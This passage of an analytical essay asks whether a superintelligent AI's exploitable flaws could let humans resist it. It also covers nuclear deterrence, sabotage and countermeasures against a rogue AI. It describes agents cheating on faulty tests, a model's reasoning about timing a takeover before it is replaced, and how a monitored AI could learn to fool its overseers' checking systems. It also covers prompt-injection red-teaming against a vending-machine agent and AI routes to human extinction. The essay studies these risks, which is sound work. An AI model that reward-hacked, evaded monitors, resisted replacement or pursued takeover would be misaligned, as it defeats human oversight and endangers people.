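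Longer reasoning can also give an attacker more to exploit. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found that smaller open models became more robust with more thinking time as long as their reasoning stayed hidden. When an attacker could access the reasoning, more thinking time made the models less robust. This would matter most to an attacker with a copy of the AI, who could read every step of its reasoning.

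KataGo is another reason not to rely on thinking time, since the undefended program remained vulnerable to the circular attack at every amount of search that researchers tried. More thinking helps a model only if it can recognise its mistake. A language model that rereads a suspicious instruction may detect that the instruction did not come from its user. But KataGo's network misjudged the ring of stones in position after position, so further search mostly repeated the error.

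None of this suggests that flaws disappear as a side effect of greater intelligence. The large improvements came mostly from specific work on safeguards or from using more computation for each answer. A superintelligence could presumably do that work itself, much faster than people do. It would still have to find the flaws first, and it would have to divert computation from its goals.

### Too many features in too few dimensions

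If developers knew why adversarial inputs work, they could better predict whether larger models will also be vulnerable to them. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, test a theory that researchers at Anthropic suggested in 2022. The theory is based on how a neural network stores what it recognises.

Each layer of a network turns its input into a list of *n* numbers, which we can picture as a point in a space with *n* dimensions. Many researchers think that each feature the network recognises, such as fur or a wheel, corresponds to a direction in this space. Only *n* directions can all be at right angles to one another, but when *n* is large, far more can be nearly at right angles. A network can therefore represent many more features than the space has dimensions, which is called superposition.

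A drawback of superposition is that activating one feature also slightly activates any other feature whose direction is not quite at right angles to it. This is usually harmless, because few features are present at the same time and the network learns to filter out weak signals. But an attacker can make it harmful by activating many overlapping features at once.

For example, suppose that 400 features each overlap with the feature for "wheel" by 0.1, and that the network ignores any "wheel" signal below 0.5. An ordinary picture might fully activate three of the 400, which produces a false signal of 3 × 0.1 = 0.3, and the network ignores it. An attacker instead changes the picture so that each of the 400 becomes active by only 0.025. The false signal is then

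400 × 0.025 × 0.1 = 1,

which is as strong as if the picture contained a real wheel. The individual changes are tiny and have nothing to do with wheels, so a person looking at the picture might see only a little noise.

Gorton and Lewis first tested the theory on very small networks that had to represent 100 features in 20 dimensions. They controlled the amount of superposition by changing how rarely the features appeared. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, although vulnerability dipped when the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. When they then trained the networks against attacks, superposition fell. In one comparison, the network without this training had about twice as much interference between features.

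They also studied ResNet18, a real network that classifies photographs. Nobody can measure superposition directly in such a network, so they used a second program designed to break the network's activity down into separate features. This program was more accurate on versions of ResNet18 that had undergone adversarial training, which suggests that those versions had less superposition. As the theory predicts, attacked photographs also activated far more features than ordinary ones, with an average of about 351 compared with 126 in the last part of the network.

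The evidence that superposition contributes to adversarial errors is fairly strong in the small networks and weaker in ResNet18. Researchers cannot yet change the amount of superposition in a real network to test whether the network becomes easier to attack. Gorton and Lewis did not test language models. Prompt injection may have a different cause, because a model can interpret a planted instruction correctly and go wrong only by following it.

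If superposition is the main cause, the researchers argue, developers face an unavoidable trade-off. Superposition lets a network do the work of a much larger one, so reducing it to make the network more robust also makes the network less capable. KataGo fits this pattern, since training it against attacks made it weaker in ordinary games. But superposition may not be responsible, because training on rare attacks also leaves less training for ordinary play.

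Making a network larger would not necessarily help, because a larger network has more dimensions but may also learn more features to fill them. However, the trade-off between superposition and robustness might be mild, since some of the small networks were more robust than their amount of superposition would predict. How a network arranges its features seems to matter, as well as how many it has.

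A developer with plenty of hardware could also avoid losing capability by building a larger network with less superposition. Each copy would then need more computation, and if it needed twice as much, the same machines could run only half as many copies. That would seriously hurt a company competing on price. It would matter much less to an AI or a state that could run hundreds of millions of copies, because half of them would still be a workforce the size of a large country's.

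## The argument that flaws offset scale, premise by premise

An AI with that many copies would outnumber any army, so people who expect to resist it often count on its mistakes. The offset argument is that an AI's flaws would cancel enough of its cognitive scale for humans to hold out against it. It has six premises:

1. An AI strong enough to seek world domination would still have flaws.
2. People could find at least one of them.
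3. They could trigger it during a conflict.
4. The damage would be large enough to matter.
5. The AI would not repair the flaw first.
6. The AI would not gain more by exploiting human flaws than people gained by exploiting its own.

If one of these premises is false, people might still survive for another reason, such as owning the power stations, but not because of the AI's flaws.

### Flaws that survive training

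Every complicated program has bugs and every person has blind spots, so it would be surprising if an AI had none. Training removes the mistakes that show up in an AI's normal work but can leave others in place. A chess champion can believe in absurd conspiracies and keep winning, because those beliefs don't affect the games. Some sceptics conclude that an AI would be especially likely to blunder if it tried to conquer the world, since nobody would have trained it to do that.

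But developers do train AI in most of the skills a takeover would require. Running a multinational company also takes planning, negotiation, computer security and the management of thousands of workers. Mistakes in these skills cost customers money, so developers have a strong reason to remove them. An AI that kept making such mistakes would also be unlikely to get far enough in a takeover for humans to need a plan to resist it.

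KataGo is evidence that this pressure isn't always enough. It trained only on Go, always against an opponent trying to win, yet its worst flaw was in how it played Go.

In the essay *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (March 2023), the research group FAR.AI gives rough guesses about whether and when AI systems will become so robust that nobody could practically exploit them to cause a catastrophe. It gives a 20 percent chance that this happens before AI transforms the economy, a 45 percent chance that it happens afterwards, and a 35 percent chance that it never happens. On these odds, the first AIs powerful enough to transform the economy would have an 80 percent chance of being dangerously exploitable, and the chance would fall towards 35 percent for AIs built later.

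An early superintelligence would probably have flaws, but they might be hard to find. Wang and colleagues point out that a program trained by playing against itself tends to discover the easy exploits and become immune to them. The better the AI, the more obscure its remaining flaws are likely to be.

### Finding a flaw

KataGo's flaw went unexploited through three years of heavy use. Finding it took a copy the researchers could query, a lot of computation and some luck. In a LessWrong discussion of the work, *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, Adam Gleave of the research team recalls that after fixing KataGo's first flaw, they doubted their attacker could beat the stronger program and considered cancelling the training run. They let it continue because they had idle chips, and a few days later the attacker found a winning strategy.

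Gleave also recalls that when he started the project, about half of the people who reacted to it told him he was extremely unlikely to find such a flaw. The other half said that such flaws obviously existed and that there was no point in demonstrating one. Both groups were usually very confident.

AI can now do much of this searching. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model the company trained to attack other models, mainly by prompt injection. In a set of scenarios where human experts had also tried to attack GPT-5.1, the experts found a working attack in 13 percent and GPT-Red in 84 percent. People looking for an enemy AI's flaws would therefore want a strong AI of their own. They would also need a great deal of hardware, since training GPT-Red took about as much computation as some of OpenAI's largest post-training runs.

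GPT-Red could test its attacks on the target and see the responses. A country without a copy of its rival's AI could practise only on its own models. That might be enough if the two sides' AIs had the same flaws, as often happens in Go. One participant in the LessWrong discussion writes that all current Go programs based on neural networks badly misjudge the same positions, although different teams built them. The leading general-purpose models also have a lot in common, because their developers use similar training methods and text. GPT-Red also found working attacks against models it had not trained with.

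This makes the second premise fairly plausible for a state or company with a good AI and a large data centre, but much less plausible for people who have lost control of both.

### Using a flaw during a conflict

A flaw is useful only if people can create the conditions that trigger it. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon policy analyst, describes a case in his book *Four Battlegrounds*, retold in Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was developing a system to detect people approaching a squad of soldiers. US Marines spent six days walking around in front of the system to teach it what people look like. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to touch the robot carrying the system without being detected.

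The system did not detect any of the eight. Two somersaulted for 300 metres. Two more hid under a cardboard box, and an official could hear them giggling the whole way. Another stripped a fir tree and held it in front of him as he walked.

The Marines did this without a computer or a copy of the system. They only had to do something that was not in its training data, and they knew what was in the data because, as Futurism reports, the same eight had helped to train it. An opponent would rarely have that knowledge. The Marines could also try again if they failed, whereas a soldier spotted under a cardboard box in combat may not get a second try. Scharre himself told the magazine that the test did not show what AI could do by 2023, and the training data for 2026 models presumably includes accounts of the box trick.

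In a more recent example, GPT-Red attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, after practising against a simulation of it. GPT-Red got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents as well, and to cancel another customer's order. An attacker with a good enough imitation of an AI can therefore find a working attack by trial and error in private before using it on the real system.

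However, unlike a vending machine, an AI at war could refuse to deal with strangers. It would still have to watch the battlefield, so the most dependable triggers may be things it can't avoid observing, such as the way soldiers move. A trick that thousands of soldiers have to learn would also be hard to hide from an AI that can break into their phones.

The best time to exploit a flaw would probably be early, because Weisiger's warning in the Perry World House essay about blind spots applies especially to newly deployed AIs. After that, every successful trick gives the AI or its owners an example to learn from.

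### How much damage one flaw could do

To offset an AI's scale, a flaw would have to disable a large part of what the AI is doing, so a flaw that only lets eight Marines reach a robot would not be enough to win a war.

FAR.AI's definition of a solved problem allows an AI to keep some flaws. The problem would count as solved even if attackers could indefinitely trick the AI into giving up 10 percent more in a trade. They could also divert most of its resources for a while, as long as this did no permanent harm and they eventually ran out of tricks. An AI with both flaws could still win a war against a much weaker opponent.

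Copying could make a flaw far more damaging, because an input that fools one copy of a model is likely to fool the rest. But copies can also check one another. Suppose each copy gets a certain kind of decision wrong 1 percent of the time, and the AI puts every such decision to a vote of three copies. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03 percent

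of cases. If the same inputs fool all three, the majority is wrong in 1 percent of cases, exactly as often as a single copy. An attacker would look for inputs of that kind, against which a vote among a million copies would be no better.

But copies don't all have to do the same job. Experiments in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) show both how a fault spreads among copies and how well one copy can catch another's. Each agent had to write a program that passed a set of tests, but one test contained a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to report a task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it wrote code just to produce the wrong answer that the test expected.

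Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. How often it cheated depended heavily on what it had seen other agents do:

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, and an honest agent's warning about it | 82% |
| An unlabelled cheat, and the same warning | 20% |
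| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

Some agents cheated without first seeing a cheat. When Vaid told agents working alone that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated.

The last row of the table shows that the reviewer, which was the same model as the workers, approved only 1 of 172 cheats. So copies with identical weights don't necessarily make the same mistake if one of them is assigned to look for it. But catching the cheats didn't stop them from spreading, since about a third of the workers who then saw one cheated anyway.

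Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. Cheating among the others rose from 11 percent in the first round afterwards to 30 percent three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the rest. When honest agents posted warnings, cheating reached only 12 percent.

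People resisting an AI might exploit this by planting one bad example in files that its copies share. If the copies were writing guidance software for missiles, the software might pass its tests and then fail in use. But the spread had limits. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rules. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test. Vaid also suggests some simple precautions, such as accepting work only after it has passed hidden tests.

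The experiments all used programming tasks, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat, so they don't show how often such a fault would start by itself in a real organisation of AIs. They do suggest that a well-run AI could contain many of its copies' mistakes. The fourth premise is most convincing for a flaw that a single input triggers in every copy, including those that check the others' work.

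### Whether the AI could repair itself first

Human developers have been slow to repair KataGo. David Wu needed about five months to stop the original circular attack. He added examples of newer attacks in February 2024, but Tseng and colleagues still beat the May 2024 version.

OpenAI has automated much of this work. It trained GPT-Red alongside a group of defending models. GPT-Red earned a reward when an attack succeeded, and the defenders earned one for resisting it and finishing their original task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks, which gave the defenders harder examples to learn from. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks in training GPT-5.6.

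GPT-5.6 Sol failed against 0.05 percent of the attacks in which GPT-Red posed as the user. One type of attack had succeeded more than 95 percent of the time against GPT-5.1, but its success rate later fell below 10 percent. On OpenAI's hardest test of such attacks, the new model failed a sixth as often as the company's best model of four months earlier. OpenAI reports that these gains did not make the model less capable, whereas the defences used in KataGo made it weaker.

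A superintelligence might defend itself far better by training against its own attacks. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) trained a small open model against two attackers, with about 7 billion and 14 billion weights. The larger attacker produced the more robust defender. If this holds for much stronger models, an AI that got better at attacking would also have a better opponent to train against.

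But GPT-5.6 did best against the attacker whose attacks it had trained on. KataGo also learned to beat familiar attackers almost every time, then lost to new ones. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) says that robustness "remains far from solved". OpenAI had earlier said that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is unlikely ever to be fully solved (Fortune, 2025). The company aims to respond quickly. For example, it retrained the model behind its Atlas web browser after an automated attacker found a new class of attacks.

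An AI's flaws might also make it bad at finding those flaws. Someone completely certain of a false belief will explain away any evidence against it, and being cleverer may only make the explanations better. An AI could have this problem if it judged its repairs with the same faulty reasoning.

However, the AI only has to fix its flaws faster than people find new ones. If people found a usable flaw every 60 days and the AI needed 5 days to fix each, it would be vulnerable about 8 percent of the time. If it needed five months, as Wu did with the original attack, it would always have at least one usable flaw. Against an AI that repaired itself in days, people would have to save their best attacks and use them together.

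Retraining takes chips and time, so it would be much harder for an AI hiding on rented servers than for a state with its own data centres. An AI acting for itself might also hesitate to retrain because that could change its goals.

FAR.AI compares the contest to the history of codes. For centuries, people kept breaking one another's codes. Even the Data Encryption Standard, from 1975, was broken in 1999. Its successor, adopted in 2001, had withstood every serious attack when FAR.AI wrote its essay in 2023. If a similarly lasting defence exists for AI, a superintelligence might find it first, and the fifth premise would then be permanently false.

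### Human flaws

People have exploitable flaws too. In experiments, AI has shifted people's opinions more than champion debaters did. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* cites cults, whose members have sometimes given up their possessions, freedom and lives, even though humans evolved among other people who tried to manipulate them. Even simple training processes have produced systems that fool human judges, such as a robot that learned to look as if it were grasping an object when it wasn't.

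Nobody can retrain the human population to remove its flaws, so fraudsters use the same few tricks year after year and still find new victims. An AI could try versions of a message on a thousand people and give the one that worked best to all its copies the same day. People trying to exploit the AI would be unlikely to get even a thousand attempts.

People's main advantage is that they differ from one another. A lie that fools one official may not fool a colleague, which is one reason banks require two signatures for large payments. An AI without an army would have to deceive many people over a long period, and one report might be enough to expose it. But people also copy one another's mistakes. Vaid notes that humans, like the agents in the experiments, break rules more readily after seeing others do so with approval.

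The sixth premise therefore looks doubtful when people without AI face an AI that has time to study them. It is more plausible in a war between two states with advanced AI, because both sides have flawed people and flawed machines. FAR.AI suggests that if AI systems never become robust, such states might deter one another as nuclear powers do, because each could badly damage the other's systems. It expects this balance to be less stable than the nuclear one, since it is often hard to tell who launched a cyberattack. It also considers the possibility that one AI gains a large enough lead to defend itself against all the others. So if AI systems stayed exploitable, states might have another reason to seek a decisive advantage.

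### Multiplying the probabilities

Suppose that each of the six premises is 80 percent likely to be true, and that they are independent of one another. The chance that they are all true is

0.8^6 ≈ 26 percent.

The offset argument would then probably fail, even though each premise looked good by itself. The same arithmetic can be used against a takeover. If an AI's plan has 20 steps and each has a 95 percent chance of success, the chance that the whole plan works is

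0.95^20 ≈ 36 percent.

Either side can make the other's scenario look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps. The 80 and 95 percent figures are invented, but better estimates would not fix the method, because both calculations leave out three important things.

The first is that the steps depend on one another. If all six premises were true or false together, perhaps because they all depended on the depth of the flaws left by training, the chance that they all held would be 80 percent. If the truth of some premises made others less likely, it could be as low as zero. The premises do conflict to some extent, since the flaws most likely to survive in a strong AI are also the hardest to find. The steps of a takeover also depend on one another, since an AI that had completed the first 15 would probably be good enough to complete the last five.

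The AI's chance of success also depends on whether it can retry. If it could repeat any failed step once without anyone noticing, its chance at each step would rise to 1 − 0.05² = 99.75 percent, and its chance of completing all 20 to about 95 percent. If its first failure exposed it, the chance would stay at 36 percent. The number of failures that go unnoticed therefore matters more than the number of steps.

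Finally, the AI may have several flaws, and people need only one that works. Suppose it has five. For each one, people have an 80 percent chance of finding it, an 80 percent chance of being able to trigger it, and the same chances that it does enough damage and that the AI doesn't repair it in time. All four conditions hold for a particular flaw about 41 percent of the time. If the flaws are independent, the chance that at least one meets all four conditions is

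1 − (1 − 0.8^4)^5 ≈ 93 percent.

The other two premises, that the AI has flaws and that it doesn't gain more from human flaws, apply to all five flaws together. Multiplying by 0.8 for each of these two premises gives about 59 percent, more than twice the original figure. Adding more independent flaws could raise the result toward 64 percent, but not above it.

### An attempt that comes too early

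An AI's flaws could also help people by making it attack before it was strong enough to win. Some AIs may be strong enough to threaten people and want to take over the world, but be too weak to succeed. If one of them overestimated its chances, it would attack and fail, and the world would see what AI might do. Governments would then tighten security and spend more on research into controlling AI, or even ban the most dangerous kinds, which would make a takeover harder for the next AI.

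Epoch AI found that the models of 2026 overrate their own work, which gives some support to the premise that an AI might attempt a takeover too early. But overrating a chart is very different from misjudging its chances in a war. One objection to the premise is that a capable AI would wait, because it would have read a great deal of human writing about AIs that rebel too soon and would know that it could try only once. Few AIs, or none, might be clever enough to plan a takeover but not to see that it would fail.

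But waiting is also risky for the AI. Suppose its chance of a successful takeover doubles every month as it gathers resources, but each month its developers have a 30 percent chance of catching it or replacing it with a newer model. Waiting a month multiplies its chance of eventually succeeding by 2 × 0.7 = 1.4, so it should wait. If the monthly risk is 60 percent, waiting multiplies the chance by 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, so the AI does better to attack immediately, even if its chance is only 5 percent.

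So an AI might attack too early without being overconfident, if it had nothing to lose. Developers who monitored their models closely and replaced them often would make these attacks more common, and most of them would fail. Rivalry between AIs with different goals, as in Sotala's example, would have the same effect.

It's less clear that people would benefit. A failed attempt could still kill millions. Governments might also respond badly, as many did to Covid-19 even when the danger was obvious. And unless they stopped AI development altogether, somebody would eventually build a more capable AI. An early attempt protects people in the long run only if it leads them to improve their defenses faster than AI gets better at overcoming them. People might also learn nothing from many small failures, because an AI that failed to rent a server or bribe an engineer could look like an ordinary criminal.

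### Flaws in the systems that protect people

People would probably rely on other AIs to detect such an attempt. Developers already use AI systems to score a model's answers during training, search the model for faults and monitor its behavior. FAR.AI calls these systems helpers and expects them to have exploitable flaws as well.

FAR.AI considers the danger greatest for helpers that give feedback during training. A model learns to do whatever earns a high score, so if the helper has a flaw, training will push the model towards exploiting it. A helper that only inspects the finished model is safer, because fooling it earns the model no reward. But if a very expensive model fails a check, developers are more likely to adjust the training and test it again than to throw it away. If a dangerous model has a 10 percent chance of passing the check each time, it has about a 41 percent chance of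 passing at least once in five rounds.

One reader objected in the LessWrong discussion that people can correct a helper whenever a model learns to fool it, so a flawed helper would only mean that developers needed more human judgements. Gleave largely accepted this for the way developers trained chatbots at the time, though he thought the extra judgements could be very expensive. But he said the method stops working once a task is too complex for people to judge, because they can no longer tell that the helper has made a mistake. A superintelligence would do many such tasks.

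The reviewer in Vaid's experiments rejected nearly every cheat, which is encouraging, but the agents it reviewed had no particular reason to deceive it, whereas a hostile AI would. If developers built the helper by the same methods as the AI it watched, the two might also share blind spots, as separately built Go programs do. An AI that a helper supervised every day could learn how the helper responded to thousands of actions, while people trying to resist the AI would rarely get such a good chance to study it.

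## What people and states could still do to resist

Some ways of resisting an AI don't depend on finding a flaw in it. A country can threaten nuclear retaliation, wreck a rival's AI project before it succeeds, or cut the power to a data centre. Which of these would help depends on the opponent. A state that uses a superintelligence has cities and soldiers that its rivals can threaten, but an AI acting for itself may have neither.

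### Nuclear retaliation

A country has a second-strike capability if enough of its nuclear weapons would survive a surprise attack to devastate the attacker in return. Attacking such a country would be suicidal, however rich or well armed the attacker was. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 that a rival's second-strike capability would restrain even a state with a large lead in AI. They told the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours that the outcome of a dispute between nuclear powers depends less on which side is stronger than on which is willing to run a greater risk of nuclear war. The United States has an economy about 15 times the size of Russia's but little leverage over Russia on the matters Russia cares about most.

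Deterrence can work even if the attacker's AI makes no mistakes, because such an AI would advise its government that victory is not worth losing New York or Shanghai.

Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and the rest have to hope an ally would use them on their behalf. Nuclear deterrence also works badly against gradual threats. If a state used AI to win over another country's politicians and buy up its industries, there might never be a moment when that country's leaders would choose nuclear war.

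To dominate a nuclear power by force, an attacker would have to destroy all its weapons at once, cut the communications that carry the order to fire, or build a missile defence that could stop whatever survived.

### Hiding from an AI

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. An attacker would have to search tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and radar hardly penetrates seawater. Sound travels further, but the sea distorts it, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided with each other underwater. Russia and China also put missiles on large trucks, which they move often and can hide in tunnels, under bridges or beneath netting.

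AI might help find submarines by combining faint signals from thousands of sensors, such as sonar, instruments that detect how a steel hull disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, and satellites that scan for wakes. Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt this would be enough. Underwater drones can't stay out for long, and many sensors would have to sit in waters where the other side could sabotage them.

The attacker would also have to find everything at once. Suppose a country has 10 submarines at sea, and an AI gives the attacker a 95 percent chance of destroying each one. If these chances are independent, the attacker destroys all ten with a probability of

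0.95^10 ≈ 60 percent.

A single surviving submarine might carry 200 warheads, and a missile defence that stopped 95 percent of them would still let ten through. If the country also had 100 missile trucks, even a 99 percent chance of destroying each of the 110 targets would give only a 33 percent chance of destroying them all.

The chances might not be independent, though, because a new detection method that worked on one submarine would probably work on the others. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the United States was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. That was not enough for a first strike, because the Soviet Union also had bombers and land-based missiles.

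A country can hide its weapons by deceiving the enemy as well as by keeping the weapons quiet. It could play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers, or jam the enemy's sensors. Edward Geist, a researcher at the American research organisation RAND, argues in his 2023 book *Deterrence under Uncertainty* that AI will help the hider as well as the searcher, because it can design deceptions for the searcher's particular sensors and software.

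Some deceptions exploit a flaw in the AI, but others would work without one. A decoy that sounds exactly like a submarine would fool any listener, because nothing in the sound distinguishes the two. A decoy that fools only a neural network, as the Marines' cardboard box did, would stop working once the owner trained the network on similar tricks. Both kinds of decoy would leave the attacker unsure how well its AI worked. Lalwani asks whether an American president would believe an AI that reported the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president could not check the report without risking a nuclear war.

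Cutting communications has a similar problem. Britain's submarines carry sealed letters in which the prime minister tells the captain what to do if an attack has wiped out the government, so cutting them off from London would not necessarily stop them from firing.

### Whether AI could make a first strike affordable

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that disarming a nuclear power is physically possible but has been too expensive. He thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold. A country with a large lead in AI could then afford satellites that watch the whole ocean, using radar to detect submarines' wakes and lasers to detect submarines down to 200 metres. The radar could also find missile trucks. Underwater drones would follow any submarines the satellites found, and tens of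 thousands of interceptors in orbit would shoot down any missiles that escaped.

He also expects missiles to become accurate enough to destroy their targets with very small warheads. A first strike might then kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, and leaders might be more willing to order one.

The argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to cancel a dollar of the other side's spending. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the ratio is 10 to 1, and the country with the missiles can always afford to build more than its enemy can stop. In Pimpale's example, AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000, while the country without advanced AI still pays $1 million per missile.

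But that would be a hundredfold reduction. The tenfold reduction he forecasts would make an interceptor cost as much as a missile, so neither side would have the advantage. A much richer attacker could still win by outspending its opponent.

Even a tenfold reduction in costs looks difficult on Pimpale's own figures. He studied the accounts of two rocket companies, which spent 31 to 51 percent of their money on production and the rest on research and administration. If AI did all the research and administration for free, costs would fall only to between about a third and a half of their current level. To make them fall tenfold, AI would also have to cut production costs by between two-thirds and four-fifths. Pimpale replies that production also involves a lot of desk work, and that many components are expensive only because companies make so few of them. A device that measures which way a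 satellite is facing can cost over $100,000, though its parts may cost a few thousand.

The two sides disagree mainly about whether the threatened country would have time to respond. Everyone can see the rocket launches that put satellites and interceptors into orbit, so the country could respond by building more missile trucks and submarines. Pimpale thinks this would work only for a while, because the country would still be paying the old prices while its opponent paid new, lower ones. Lalwani says that a very fast takeoff could change whether deterrence holds. If the takeoff took years, the difficulty of finding every weapon would probably preserve deterrence.

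Trying to break deterrence could be dangerous even if it failed. A country that feared losing its weapons might decide to launch them as soon as its sensors reported an attack. Pimpale doubts that hackers could take over those warning systems outright, but thinks AI could help confuse or delay them. A confused system might also report an attack that wasn't happening.

### Sabotaging a rival's project

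A country that expected to lose its deterrent would have a strong reason to act first. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a system of deterrence based on this incentive, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If any state came close to a decisive lead, its rivals would sabotage its project. They might first use cyberattacks to spoil its training runs and, if those failed, bomb its data centres. Since every state would expect this, none would gain by racing for dominance.

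Sabotage works even if the AI has no flaws, because no model can run on burnt-out chips. Sabotage can also create a flaw: Pimpale mentions poisoning a rival's training data, which is one way to plant the kind of hidden weakness that Casper described.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a MIRI research agenda, Barnett and Scher (2025) doubt that such a system would be stable. States would have to be able to see and reach each other's projects. They probably can at the moment, because training a leading model takes many thousands of advanced chips, but that could change. The projects' security would also have to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing the model but weak enough for foreign governments to breach. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war in this scenario as high.

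States would also struggle to know when to strike, since rival governments may disagree about who is ahead. Pimpale warns that sabotage helps only early, because once the lead is large enough, the AIs that matter already exist. A state would therefore have to risk war over a project before it had produced anything dangerous.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, use this danger to argue against racing at all. If a superintelligence would let its owner overcome nuclear deterrence, China and Russia would have good reason to attack an American project before it was finished. They might gamble that a limited attack on data centres and chip factories would lead only to a limited war. A superintelligence that could defeat a superpower's army would also be a mortal danger to its makers if they lost control of it.

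Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back together than race, but will race if it expects the other to. Suppose a state values joint restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, a race between both at 2, and holding back while the other races at 1. If it thinks the other will hold back with probability *q*, its two choices are worth

holding back: 4*q* + 1 × (1 − *q*) = 1 + 3*q*

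racing: 3*q* + 2 × (1 − *q*) = 2 + *q*.

Holding back is better whenever *q*, the probability that the other side holds back, is above one half. Inspections that made each side reasonably confident that the other would hold back could therefore prevent a race without any sabotage. But this works only if governments agree that winning would be worse than joint restraint. If a state valued racing alone at 5, racing would be worth 2 + 3*q*, which is more than holding back is worth at any value of *q*.

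### Could an AI kill everyone?

Threats of retaliation would do little to deter an AI that had no country and didn't care about any cities. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), Bengio and colleagues judged in their safety report that the AI systems of early 2026 could not cause humanity to lose control. Models have since become much better at hacking, which is one of the abilities an AI would need to do this.

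In 2025 a physical scientist, an engineer and a mathematician at RAND studied the worst case, in which an AI tries to kill every human being. They asked whether it could succeed using nuclear war, disease or climate change, not whether it would want to. They started from the hypothesis that people are too numerous, adaptable and scattered for an AI to kill them all, and tried to disprove it. The scientist, Michael Vermeer, describes the work in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American.

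They concluded that even if an AI fired all of the more than 12,000 nuclear warheads in the world, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would probably leave some survivors. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave over 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. But the team thought a combination of diseases could probably kill nearly everyone, if the AI also found a way to reach communities that cut themselves off. The AI could also make the planet uninhabitable by secretly producing a few hundred million tonnes of greenhouse gases far more powerful than carbon dioxide.

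The team could not rule out extinction, though each method of causing it would be immensely difficult. They thought an AI could succeed only if it had extinction as a goal, controlled the necessary weapons or factories, got people to help it while hiding what it was doing, and kept running after society collapsed.

This protection comes from the number of people and where they live, so it doesn't depend on a flaw in the AI. But it protects against extinction rather than defeat, since a few thousand people could survive near the poles without having resisted the AI. The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on such dangers, replied that an AI already in control could order part of the population to kill the rest, and would face no time limit.

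### Attacking an AI that has spread everywhere

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, asks what the United States could do if a hostile AI had copied itself onto computers around the world and was about to cause a catastrophe. He looks for measures that would work worldwide and that the United States could take alone at short notice, and examines three.

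The most violent is to explode nuclear weapons in space. Each explosion would send out an electromagnetic pulse that creates high voltages in wires and can destroy the electronics attached to them. The strongest part of the pulse would cover only about 100,000 square kilometres, however. Covering a tenth of the world's 150 million square kilometres of land would take

15,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 150 explosions,

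with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover. Nobody knows how much damage they would do. A windowless building with metal walls weakens the pulse about tenfold, and large data centres may be similarly well shielded. Long power lines would pick up far more of it, so people might lose their electricity while many of the AI's chips survived. Other nuclear powers would probably mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear attack and fire back.

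Vermeer's second option is to shut down the internet so that the AI's copies could not spread further or work together. He considers three ways to do this.

| Method | What the United States would have to control | How the AI might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the largest networks from directing traffic | Nearly all of the largest network companies, most of them probably foreign | Find routes through smaller or private networks |
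| Shut down the central servers that translate website names into numerical addresses | 12 organisations, nine of them based in the United States | Use the numerical addresses directly |
| Disconnect the places where networks meet, and undersea cables | Over 1,000 sites and hundreds of cables, though the busiest 10 to 20 sites and the main groups of cables carry most traffic | Use satellites and private cables |

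A shutdown would also stop banks, traffic control and many hospital and military systems from working properly. It would only contain the AI, so people would still have to find and delete every copy, and organise the search without the internet.

The third option is to release other AI programs to fight the hostile one. One kind, which Vermeer adapts from Geist's idea of "digital vermin", would break into one computer after another, modify itself to survive in each, and use up the processing power the hostile AI needed. Another kind would find the hostile AI's copies and delete them. It might have whole data centres to run on, while the hostile AI had only the machines it could break into. But a program independent enough to win might itself escape human control, and strict limits to prevent that might make it lose.

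The pulse and the internet shutdown don't depend on a flaw in the AI, but both kinds of program need a weakness somewhere, because they have to break into computers that the AI has taken over and may have secured.

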